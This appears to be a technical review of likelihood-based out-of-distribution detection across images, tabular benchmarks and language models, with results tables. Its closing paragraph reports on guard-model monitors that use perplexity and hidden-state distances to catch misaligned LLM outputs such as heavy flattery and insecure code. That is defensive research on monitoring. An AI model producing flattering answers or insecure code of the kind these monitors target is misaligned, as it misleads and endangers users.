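Bhuyan proves that the combined detector catches at least as many OOD inputs as its best member, but only if both use the same threshold on the rank. At that threshold, the combination also raises more false alarms. To keep the total at 5% with three independent encoders, each may raise false alarms on only about 1.7% of ID images. Combining encoders can lower the score by more than 0.02. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the combination scored 0.806 against SVHN, while CLIP alone scored 0.903.

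## Why does the plain likelihood do well on tabular data?

A density model of learned features takes hundreds of numbers per image instead of thousands. Many tables have fewer than twenty columns, and on most of those tested so far, thresholding the likelihood works well without an encoder. Research on tables usually calls OOD inputs anomalies, for example fraudulent payments among ordinary ones. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) already described the likelihood of a well-fitted flow as the ideal anomaly score, although few people were using flows for this purpose at the time.

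Kim and colleagues tested the rule on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, the most widely used benchmark in this field. Their flow is NICE, an early design whose coupling layers shift numbers but never scale them. The volume term is therefore constant, and the log-likelihood equals

−½ ‖f(x)‖² + constant

where f(x) is the vector that the flow produces from the record x. Low likelihood simply means that a record lands far from the origin. The flow trained on half of the normal records in each dataset, and the test set contained the other half and all the anomalies. The table compares it with five of its 13 rivals, averaged over ten runs.

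| Method | Average AUROC | Average rank (of 14) | In the top two | Ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, plain likelihood | 0.858 | 3.74 | 40% | 6% |
| DRL | 0.836 | 5.04 | 21% | 9% |
| ICL | 0.821 | 5.70 | 30% | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 6.11 | 17% | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 | 6.23 | 19% | 21% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.656 | 10.34 | 6% | 77% |

DRL and ICL are neural networks designed to find anomalies in tables. The local outlier factor compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours, and an isolation forest counts how many random splits it takes to separate a record from the rest. The flow stands out for rarely doing badly. ICL also reaches the top two fairly often, but comes ninth or lower on a quarter of the datasets.

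The typicality test, a correction designed for images, made the results worse. It averaged 0.818 with the same flow, because it also flags unusually high likelihoods, which helped little on these tables. More flexible flows did not help either. RealNVP averaged 0.848, and MAF, an autoregressive flow, beat NICE on only two of the seven datasets where MAF's training was stable. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) objects that flows trade flexibility for speed, because they must be invertible and have a manageable volume term. But NICE, the least flexible flow, did best on these tables, and Kim and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

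ADBench also includes ten sets of image and text features, which *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes as the outputs of pretrained networks, such as ResNet for images and Transformers for text. The flow beat six other neural methods on nine of the ten. It scored 0.953 on CIFAR-10, 0.946 on FashionMNIST and 0.910 on photographs of manufacturing defects, but only 0.759 on news articles, 0.584 on SVHN and 0.501 on IMDb film reviews. The SVHN test treats one class of digit as normal and the others as anomalies, so it is unrelated to the CIFAR-10 → SVHN inversion. None of the other six methods scored above 0.577 on SVHN or 0.540 on IMDb, so the features probably contain little that separates normal examples from anomalies.

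### When does a low score count as a failure?

Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier reported that ID and OOD likelihoods overlap heavily on two tabular datasets. Kim and colleagues reply that overlap alone proves little, because any AUROC below 1 involves some overlap and the dataset may just be hard. They therefore define a "counterintuitive" failure relative to other detectors. It occurs when both of these conditions hold:

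- the share of rivals with a higher AUROC than the likelihood exceeds β
- the smallest lead among those rivals exceeds γ

None of the 47 tabular datasets meets the definition at any of the settings they tried, with β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6. CIFAR-10 → SVHN does meet it, with an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow and over 0.90 for several other methods.

Yeast is the hardest case for the definition and the only table on which the flow scores below 0.5, with an AUROC of 0.4652. Seven of the 13 other detectors do better, too few to meet the definition even at the lowest β. Their leads range from 0.0002, for a neural method called MCM, to 0.166, for DeepSVDD, which scores 0.6315. Eight of the 13 also score below 0.5. Kim and colleagues conclude that yeast is hard for detectors in general and does not count as a failure of the likelihood.

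One objection is that a relative definition of failure hides real inversions that the rival detectors share. They answer that a failure is surprising only if comparable detectors avoid it. That is a good reason not to blame the likelihood for an AUROC of 0.6 on a hard dataset, but it is less convincing below 0.5, because difficulty pulls an AUROC towards 0.5 and not past it. Yeast looks like a mild but real inversion that many detectors share. The flow's AUROC there is 0.465, so reversing its ranking would give 0.535. MAF scores even lower than NICE on yeast, and it is the only dataset on which the typicality test clearly helps.

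The second condition is also easy to fail. If the likelihood scored 0.10, twelve rivals scored 0.95 and one scored 0.11, the smallest lead over the likelihood would be 0.01, so the case would not count. When Kim and colleagues lowered γ, the first dataset to meet the definition was Lymphography rather than yeast, even though the flow scores 0.975 on Lymphography and ten rivals score only slightly higher. The definition tests whether the likelihood is a poor choice compared with the alternatives, not whether it ranks anomalies backwards.

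The main finding does not depend on it. Only one of the 47 AUROCs is below 0.5, and only five are below 0.6. The largest lead any rival has on any of the tables is DeepSVDD's 0.166 on yeast, so replacing the smallest lead with the average or the largest would not change the conclusion for γ of 0.3 or more. By comparison, the lead on CIFAR-10 → SVHN is more than 0.8.

### Fewer features

Kim and colleagues give two explanations, and the first is that tables have fewer dimensions. They start from the entropy identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If the model is perfect and the features of ID records are independent, the identity splits into one term per feature:

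E_ID[log p] − E_OOD[log p] = Σᵢ [KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ) + H(qᵢ) − H(pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the ID and OOD distributions of feature i. If every term is negative by at least some fixed amount, the gap grows in proportion to the number of features d. The AUROC then normally falls towards zero as features are added, for the reason given in the earlier Gaussian example. If only the total is negative, Kim and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the gap falls with d, so the inversion may worsen as features are added, but doesn't have to. Another theorem allows features to depend on one another within separate groups.

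The same arithmetic also strengthens a correct ranking. Suppose ID features are independent standard normals, the model is perfect, and OOD features have the same mean but a different standard deviation. The AUROC of the plain likelihood is then

| Number of features | OOD standard deviation 0.5 | OOD standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
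| 20 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Low dimension makes an existing inversion milder, but it does not explain why inversions are so rare in tabular data. Twenty features are enough for an almost complete inversion, and many tables have more.

The experiments fit this reading. Kim and colleagues compressed images into a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on those. Going from 1,024 components to 30 moved AUROCs towards chance (0.5) from both sides. The AUROC rose from 0.08 to 0.35 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN and from 0.12 to 0.47 for CelebA against SVHN, and fell from 0.99 to 0.86 for SVHN against CIFAR-100. With 30 components, about as many as an ordinary table has columns, all three pairs with SVHN as the OOD set still had AUROCs below 0.5.

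InternetAds, the ADBench table with the most features (1,555), gives mixed evidence. After compression to 500 components, the flow scores 0.818, and dropping a tenth of the components raises the score to 0.858. But the flow scores 0.875 on the original features, so the number of features did not cause a failure.

High dimension can also make a flow fit badly. Kim and colleagues trained flows on one Gaussian and tested them against another with a different mean and the same entropy, which a perfect model would rank correctly. With NICE, the AUROC dropped sharply between 1,000 and 5,000 dimensions in the easier settings and earlier in the harder ones. They do not attribute the drop to dimension alone, because it disappeared when they changed the network's activation function and they did not see it in real data.

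### Weaker correlation

The second explanation builds on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works on almost any image. Tables have fewer such shortcuts, because a customer's age is much less useful for predicting their account balance than a pixel is for predicting the one beside it.

Kim and colleagues measure correlation across a whole dataset by dividing its intrinsic dimension by the number of features. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary, and they estimate it from the distances between nearest neighbours. Strong correlation gives a low ratio.

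| Dataset | Features | Intrinsic dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 11 | 0.004 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 7 | 0.002 |
| MNIST | 784 | 15 | 0.019 |
| Landsat (table) | 36 | 14 | 0.389 |
| MagicGamma (table) | 10 | 7 | 0.700 |
| Waveform (table) | 21 | 17 | 0.810 |

The contrast with images is large, but within tables the link between the ratio and the flow's success is harder to judge. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow ranks third or lower, 82% have a ratio below 0.5. The paper gives no matching figure for the 19 on which it ranks first or second, so we can't tell whether 82% is high. The credit-card fraud table is a counterexample because its ratio is low, with an intrinsic dimension of about 4 and 29 features, yet the flow ranks first on it.

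The image features also fit this explanation poorly. Their intrinsic dimension is 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN, out of 512 features, which gives ratios of about 0.04. Kim and colleagues stress that these ratios are higher than for pixels, but they are much closer to MNIST's than to those of the tables shown here. The flow still scores 0.953 on the CIFAR-10 features, so a low ratio may be a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict failure.

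Both explanations imply that the likelihood should work poorly on tables that resemble images. Kim and colleagues give genomic and metagenomic data as examples, which can have tens of thousands of similar, strongly correlated features. Biologists usually condense such data before analysing them, for instance by grouping more than 25,000 genes into sets with related functions. The study did not test this prediction on raw tables of this kind.

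### What the anomalies look like

The anomalies themselves may be a third cause, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In the Gaussian example, the result depended on whether OOD records were more or less spread out than ID ones. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, argue that ADBench mostly contains the more spread-out kind of anomaly, which resembles Gaussian noise and stands out across many features. They infer this from which detectors succeed. One of the best on ADBench effectively ranks records by their distance to their nearest neighbours. Another, FoMo-0D, was trained only on synthetic tables whose anomalies came from the same distribution as the normal records, but with inflated variances. This evidence is indirect, but if they are right, ADBench favours the plain likelihood.

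Kim and colleagues also tested the flow on four kinds of artificial anomaly, and it scored at least 0.99 on each. They made the anomalies by widening the normal clusters, moving them, scattering points over the whole range, or breaking the dependence between features. All four methods tend to put anomalies where normal records are sparse. None reproduces the case in which the likelihood fails on images, where OOD inputs fall in a dense region. A tabular example would be a fraudster who keeps every payment close to the average.

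The choice of encoding matters too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that tables mix feature types with no common scale, so density depends on their numerical encoding. Changing income from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies every density by 1,000 and leaves a perfect model's ranking unchanged, but replacing income with its logarithm can reorder the records, as Le Lan and Dinh's coordinate argument predicts. With a simple encoding that gives each category its own column, the flow still ranked first among seven neural methods on a table of network intrusions (0.960) and second on census records (0.719).

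Real training data may also contain undetected anomalies. When Kim and colleagues added anomalies to the training data, equal to 5% of the normal records, the AUROC on three tables fell by 2.5 to 5.5 points compared with clean data. *Noise-Robust Density Estimation for Tabular Data Anomaly Detection* raises a different problem, that harmless changes in sensors or surroundings can make ordinary records look improbable and set off false alarms.

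### How far the ranking can be trusted

Kim and colleagues used labelled anomalies to choose one configuration for each method that had settings to tune, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Tuning each method separately on each dataset raises the flow's average by only 0.012, to 0.869, while DRL's rises to 0.860 and that of GOAD, another neural method, rises by 0.112. This halves the flow's lead over DRL, but the flow's low sensitivity to tuning is useful to someone who has to choose settings without labelled anomalies.

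Kim and colleagues' comparison of the flow with 13 rivals also omits some of the strongest detectors. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues report that the best two methods in an earlier ADBench comparison were DTE, a diffusion-based detector, and plain nearest neighbours. Kim and colleagues tested neither, so the flow's first place does not make it the best detector known on ADBench.

MacrOData is a much larger test, with 2,446 datasets. It includes no flow, but one of its 14 methods, EGMM, averages the log-likelihoods of several Gaussian mixtures and flags points where the average is low. EGMM has the second-best average rank, 4.88, just behind OutFormer at 4.84. OutFormer is a network pretrained on synthetic tables that needs no further training. Nearest neighbours has an average rank of 6.68. These ranks are based on a different accuracy measure from AUROC, and OutFormer's lead is clearer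 in the paired tests than in the average ranks.

EGMM's result in this comparison is more persuasive than a first place on ADBench for two reasons. Methods with settings received their average score over several configurations instead of their best one, so labelled anomalies did not help to choose the settings. EGMM also selects its density models without anomalies, by discarding mixtures that give low likelihood to training records they were not fitted to. The benchmark's synthetic part includes 160 datasets drawn from Gaussian mixtures, which suit EGMM, but they make up under 7% of the total. However, fitting many mixtures makes EGMM slower than most of the other classical methods.

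## Is a language model's likelihood a good score for unfamiliar text?

Text consists of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a language model gives each text a true probability instead of a density. Texts also vary in length, unlike images of a fixed size or records in a table, and every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood. Researchers therefore usually average over the tokens and report the perplexity:

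PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens. At a perplexity of 10, the model predicts the text about as well as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is the counterpart of bits per dimension, and the threshold rule flags inputs whose perplexity is high.

### Dull sentences and rare words

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, in this case cardiology notes. The table gives made-up probabilities for the five tokens in each of two sentences, counting the full stop.

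| Sentence | Token probabilities | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you very much." (OOD) | 0.02, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 | −6.0 | 3.3 |
| "Biopsy confirmed cardiac sarcoidosis." (ID) | 0.01, 0.1, 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 | −14.5 | 18.2 |

The polite sentence has nothing to do with cardiology, but it scores as far more familiar than the medical sentence. The words after "Thank" are easy to guess, whereas the medical sentence names a rare disease. Similarly, a model of detailed photographs assigns a high likelihood to a smooth image.

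Repetition has a similar effect. If someone pastes the polite sentence ten times and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95, the perplexity falls from 3.3 to about 1.2, while the total log-likelihood falls from −6.0 to −8.3. Repetition therefore makes the text look more familiar by the average log-likelihood per token but less familiar by the total.

Total log-likelihood and perplexity also treat length differently. A 300-token cardiology note with a perplexity of 8 has a log-likelihood of about −624, so the total ranks it far below any short sentence. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over tokens, but that makes it depend on how the model splits words. If "sarcoidosis" takes four tokens instead of one and the last three are almost certain given the first, the total hardly changes, but the perplexity of a short medical sentence containing the word can drop from 18.2 to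 about 6.1.

### The perplexity of the model's own output

A language model can score its input by the probability p(x), which indicates how familiar the input is, or its output by the conditional probability p(y | x), which indicates how predictable the output is given the input. Many summarization and translation models learn only p(y | x), so "perplexity" in studies of these models means the perplexity of the output.

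A model can respond to an unfamiliar input with a stock sentence in which it is highly confident. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, describe a summarization model trained on BBC articles that often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

One study fine-tuned a language model on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries, and tested it on other news, forum posts and chats. The perplexities of the model's outputs overlapped heavily across these sources, and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail had lower perplexity than XSum's own.

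Their alternative uses the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token. They average the last layer's hidden states over all output tokens, fit a Gaussian to the averages from the training data, and measure a new output's squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) from it. They then subtract the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to broad web text:

RMD = MD − MD_background

The relative distance (RMD) is in effect a likelihood ratio with a background model, computed on hidden states. Another score tested comes from a simple classifier trained to separate in-distribution hidden states from those of web text. The table gives AUROCs with XSum as the in-distribution set and all scores computed from the output.

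| OOD set | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 | 0.982 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Chats | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The plain distance beats perplexity in every test, even though it needs no background text. In English–French translation, perplexity scored between 0.343 and 0.657 on nine out-of-distribution sets. The relative distance, computed on the input's hidden states, scored between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of them but only 0.389 on legal texts. No method scored above 0.511 on legal texts, which share more single words with the training data than any other test set.

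*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tasks, with more mixed results. For summarization, perplexity again did badly, scoring 0.417 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and averaging 0.638 on four sets. For translation, it averaged 0.723, slightly above the Mahalanobis distance on output states (0.715) and below nearest neighbours (0.744).

On translations of computing texts, perplexity scored 0.343 in the 2022 study by Ren and colleagues and 0.913 in the later one by Hofmann and colleagues. Training length may partly explain the gap, since Ren and colleagues trained their translation model for two million steps and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. Hidden-state scores also vary between the papers. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the Mahalanobis distance on output states scored 0.944 in the 2022 study and 0.627 in the later one, possibly because the 2022 study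 fitted its Gaussian to human-written summaries.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between translation and summarization to the number of good answers each task allows. A sentence usually has few correct translations, so uncertainty about the next word suggests a problem. But an article has many good summaries, so the model can be uncertain how to word one even when the article is familiar.

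### The original model as a stand-in for other text

Someone who fine-tunes a language model ends up with two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use both and flag inputs for which this ratio is high:

S(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Using the likelihood alone replaces the OOD density in the Neyman–Pearson ratio with a uniform distribution, which for text means assuming that OOD inputs are random strings. But the OOD inputs sent to a cardiology system are nearly always ordinary language. The original model was trained on a vast range of such language, so its distribution approximates the OOD density much better than a uniform one does.

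Earlier likelihood ratios needed a background model trained for the purpose. This one uses the model that fine-tuning started from, so a user who has kept that model doesn't have to train another and only has to evaluate each input a second time. Zhang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so one copy of those weights can serve both models.

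In the hospital example, suppose the original model gives the polite sentence a log-likelihood of −4 and the medical sentence −22. The log-ratios are then 2.0 and −7.5, so the polite sentence correctly looks less familiar. The log-ratio is simply the log-likelihood that a text lost through fine-tuning, which gives

E_OOD[log S] − E_ID[log S] = average gain from fine-tuning on ID text − average gain on OOD text

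The entropies of both kinds of text cancel in the ratio, so predictable text doesn't automatically score higher. The ratio works to the extent that fine-tuning improves predictions more for in-distribution text than for out-of-distribution text.

The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. SNIPS and CLINC150 contain short requests to digital assistants, with some types of request held out as OOD. In the spam tests, ordinary messages are ID, and the fine-tuning data contained no spam.

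| ID → OOD | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts → full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS, held-out requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150, held-out requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron email → spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin email → spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages → spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The paper writes the likelihood baseline with the same symbol as the original model, but the strong results on requests and text messages make more sense if the baseline comes from the fine-tuned model.

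The 0.008 is an extreme inversion, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences. Perplexity averages over tokens and would remove most of that effect, so comparing the ratio with an unaveraged likelihood probably exaggerates what the ratio adds. Length may also help the ratio here, because a long post accumulates the gain from fine-tuning over hundreds of tokens, while a short sentence has a log-ratio near zero whatever its content. But length can't explain the whole result, because full film reviews are also long and the ratio still reaches 1.000 on them. The test is also easy, since distances between the hidden states of RoBERTa, a much smaller model, had already scored at least 0.99 on the newsgroup pairs in the table.

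On CLINC150, the ratio beat the other label-free methods, but a Mahalanobis method that uses the labels of the 150 familiar request types reached 0.982.

The assumption about OOD text behind the likelihood ratio fails for text-message spam. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so the original model also assigns their messages low probability, and taking the ratio cancels some of the evidence that they are OOD. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary messages, the ratio lets through 49% of spam, compared with 9% for the likelihood. Fine-tuning the background model on known spam raises the ratio's AUROC to 1.000, but this requires examples of the OOD inputs.

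The ratio can also fail on questions sent to specialised chat models. For a mathematics model with mathematics problems as the in-distribution set, the ratio of the question's probabilities scored 0.214 against general reading-comprehension questions and 0.130 against yes-or-no questions. This is probably because developers often train chat models to predict only the answers, so fine-tuning may not make familiar questions more probable.

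Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model write an answer and compute the ratio on that. They recommend using the answer's probability without conditioning on the question, which scored 0.638 and 0.614 on the same two pairs. Conditioning on the question raised those scores to 0.739 and 0.751, but with a legal model it lowered them from 0.908 and 0.888 to 0.392 and 0.131. With a larger mathematics model and school-level problems as the in-distribution set, the recommended score fell to 0.496 against the reading-comprehension questions, no better than guessing.

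### Does high perplexity mean unfamiliar training data?

With a general-purpose model, "in-distribution" might mean everything in its original training data, which few developers publish. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use perplexity as a substitute for checking those data. They tested whether a model still distinguishes true from false statements internally when the wording is unfamiliar. They made statements less familiar by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. Classifiers using the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false original statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the separation weakened as perplexity rose.

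The language model OLMo has public training data, Dolma, so it can be used to test whether perplexity tracks familiarity. One study measured OLMo's average perplexity on each altered version of a set of true and false statements and compared it with how often the statements' six-token sequences occur in Dolma. The correlation was −0.69, so versions with more common sequences tended to have lower perplexity.

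This is direct evidence, which the image studies lack, but it is modest. The correlation is based on only twelve versions of one set, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly −0.2 to −0.9. Each point also averages over many statements, which smooths out the differences between dull and rare sentences. The result therefore supports perplexity more as a measure of how far a whole collection has shifted than as a score for a single input. Some of the agreement also comes from the kinds of change the researchers chose, because typos both break up six-token sequences and make the next token harder to guess.

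Translating statements into French did not measurably raise Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity, yet it weakened the separation of true from false statements more than the perplexity would suggest. French is familiar to a model trained on several languages, but French inputs are out-of-distribution for a system built only for English statements. A detector that used only perplexity would miss them.

### Comparisons from 2026

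Hofmann and colleagues also tested the perplexity of the input, using Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters that is very small by current standards and was trained on a public collection called the Pile. The other methods all use hidden states. AP-OOD, the paper's own method, addresses a weakness of averaging these states across tokens. Suppose each in-distribution text has two tokens, with hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each out-of-distribution text has tokens with hidden states (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate the two kinds of text. AP-OOD learns weights that emphasise particular tokens before it measures distance.

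| OOD set | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.867 |

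Perplexity clearly beats the two simple hidden-state scores on average, the reverse of the summarization result. AP-OOD does better still, but only slightly at a strict threshold, where its average FPR95 is 56%, compared with 59% for perplexity. On 4chan posts, perplexity misses fewer OOD texts than AP-OOD does (73% against 88%). In their main experiments, Hofmann and colleagues also chose AP-OOD's settings using a separate set of outlier texts, which perplexity does not need.

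Simple distances may work better on larger models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that cosine distance between hidden states is highly effective for the LLaMA family, because these models spread their representations evenly in all directions. It also reports that fine-tuning on in-distribution data can improve detection. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue instead that fine-tuning for a task breaks up the clusters that make out-of-distribution texts easy to spot.

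Ganguly and colleagues also reject the ratio of the original model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's, because it takes too much computation and assumes that the original model covers every anomaly. The spam results support the objection about coverage, but the one about computation is weaker because their own detector runs three separate text encoders. The detector computes numbers that describe each prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbours, then fits a density to those numbers using only safe prompts.

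On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, the detector flags 2% of safe prompts when it catches 95% of the harmful texts, while the best rival flags 75% of safe prompts at the same catch rate. But the safe prompts are instructions written for chatbots and the harmful texts come from separate collections, so the detector may partly be separating texts by source or style.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026) adds perplexity and a Mahalanobis distance on hidden states to guard models, which are language models that check for misaligned behaviour. Perplexity helps when many tokens are surprising, as in heavily flattering answers, while the distance helps more with insecure code. Adding both raised the detection rate for misaligned cases by an average of 7 percentage points and helped on every dataset but one.
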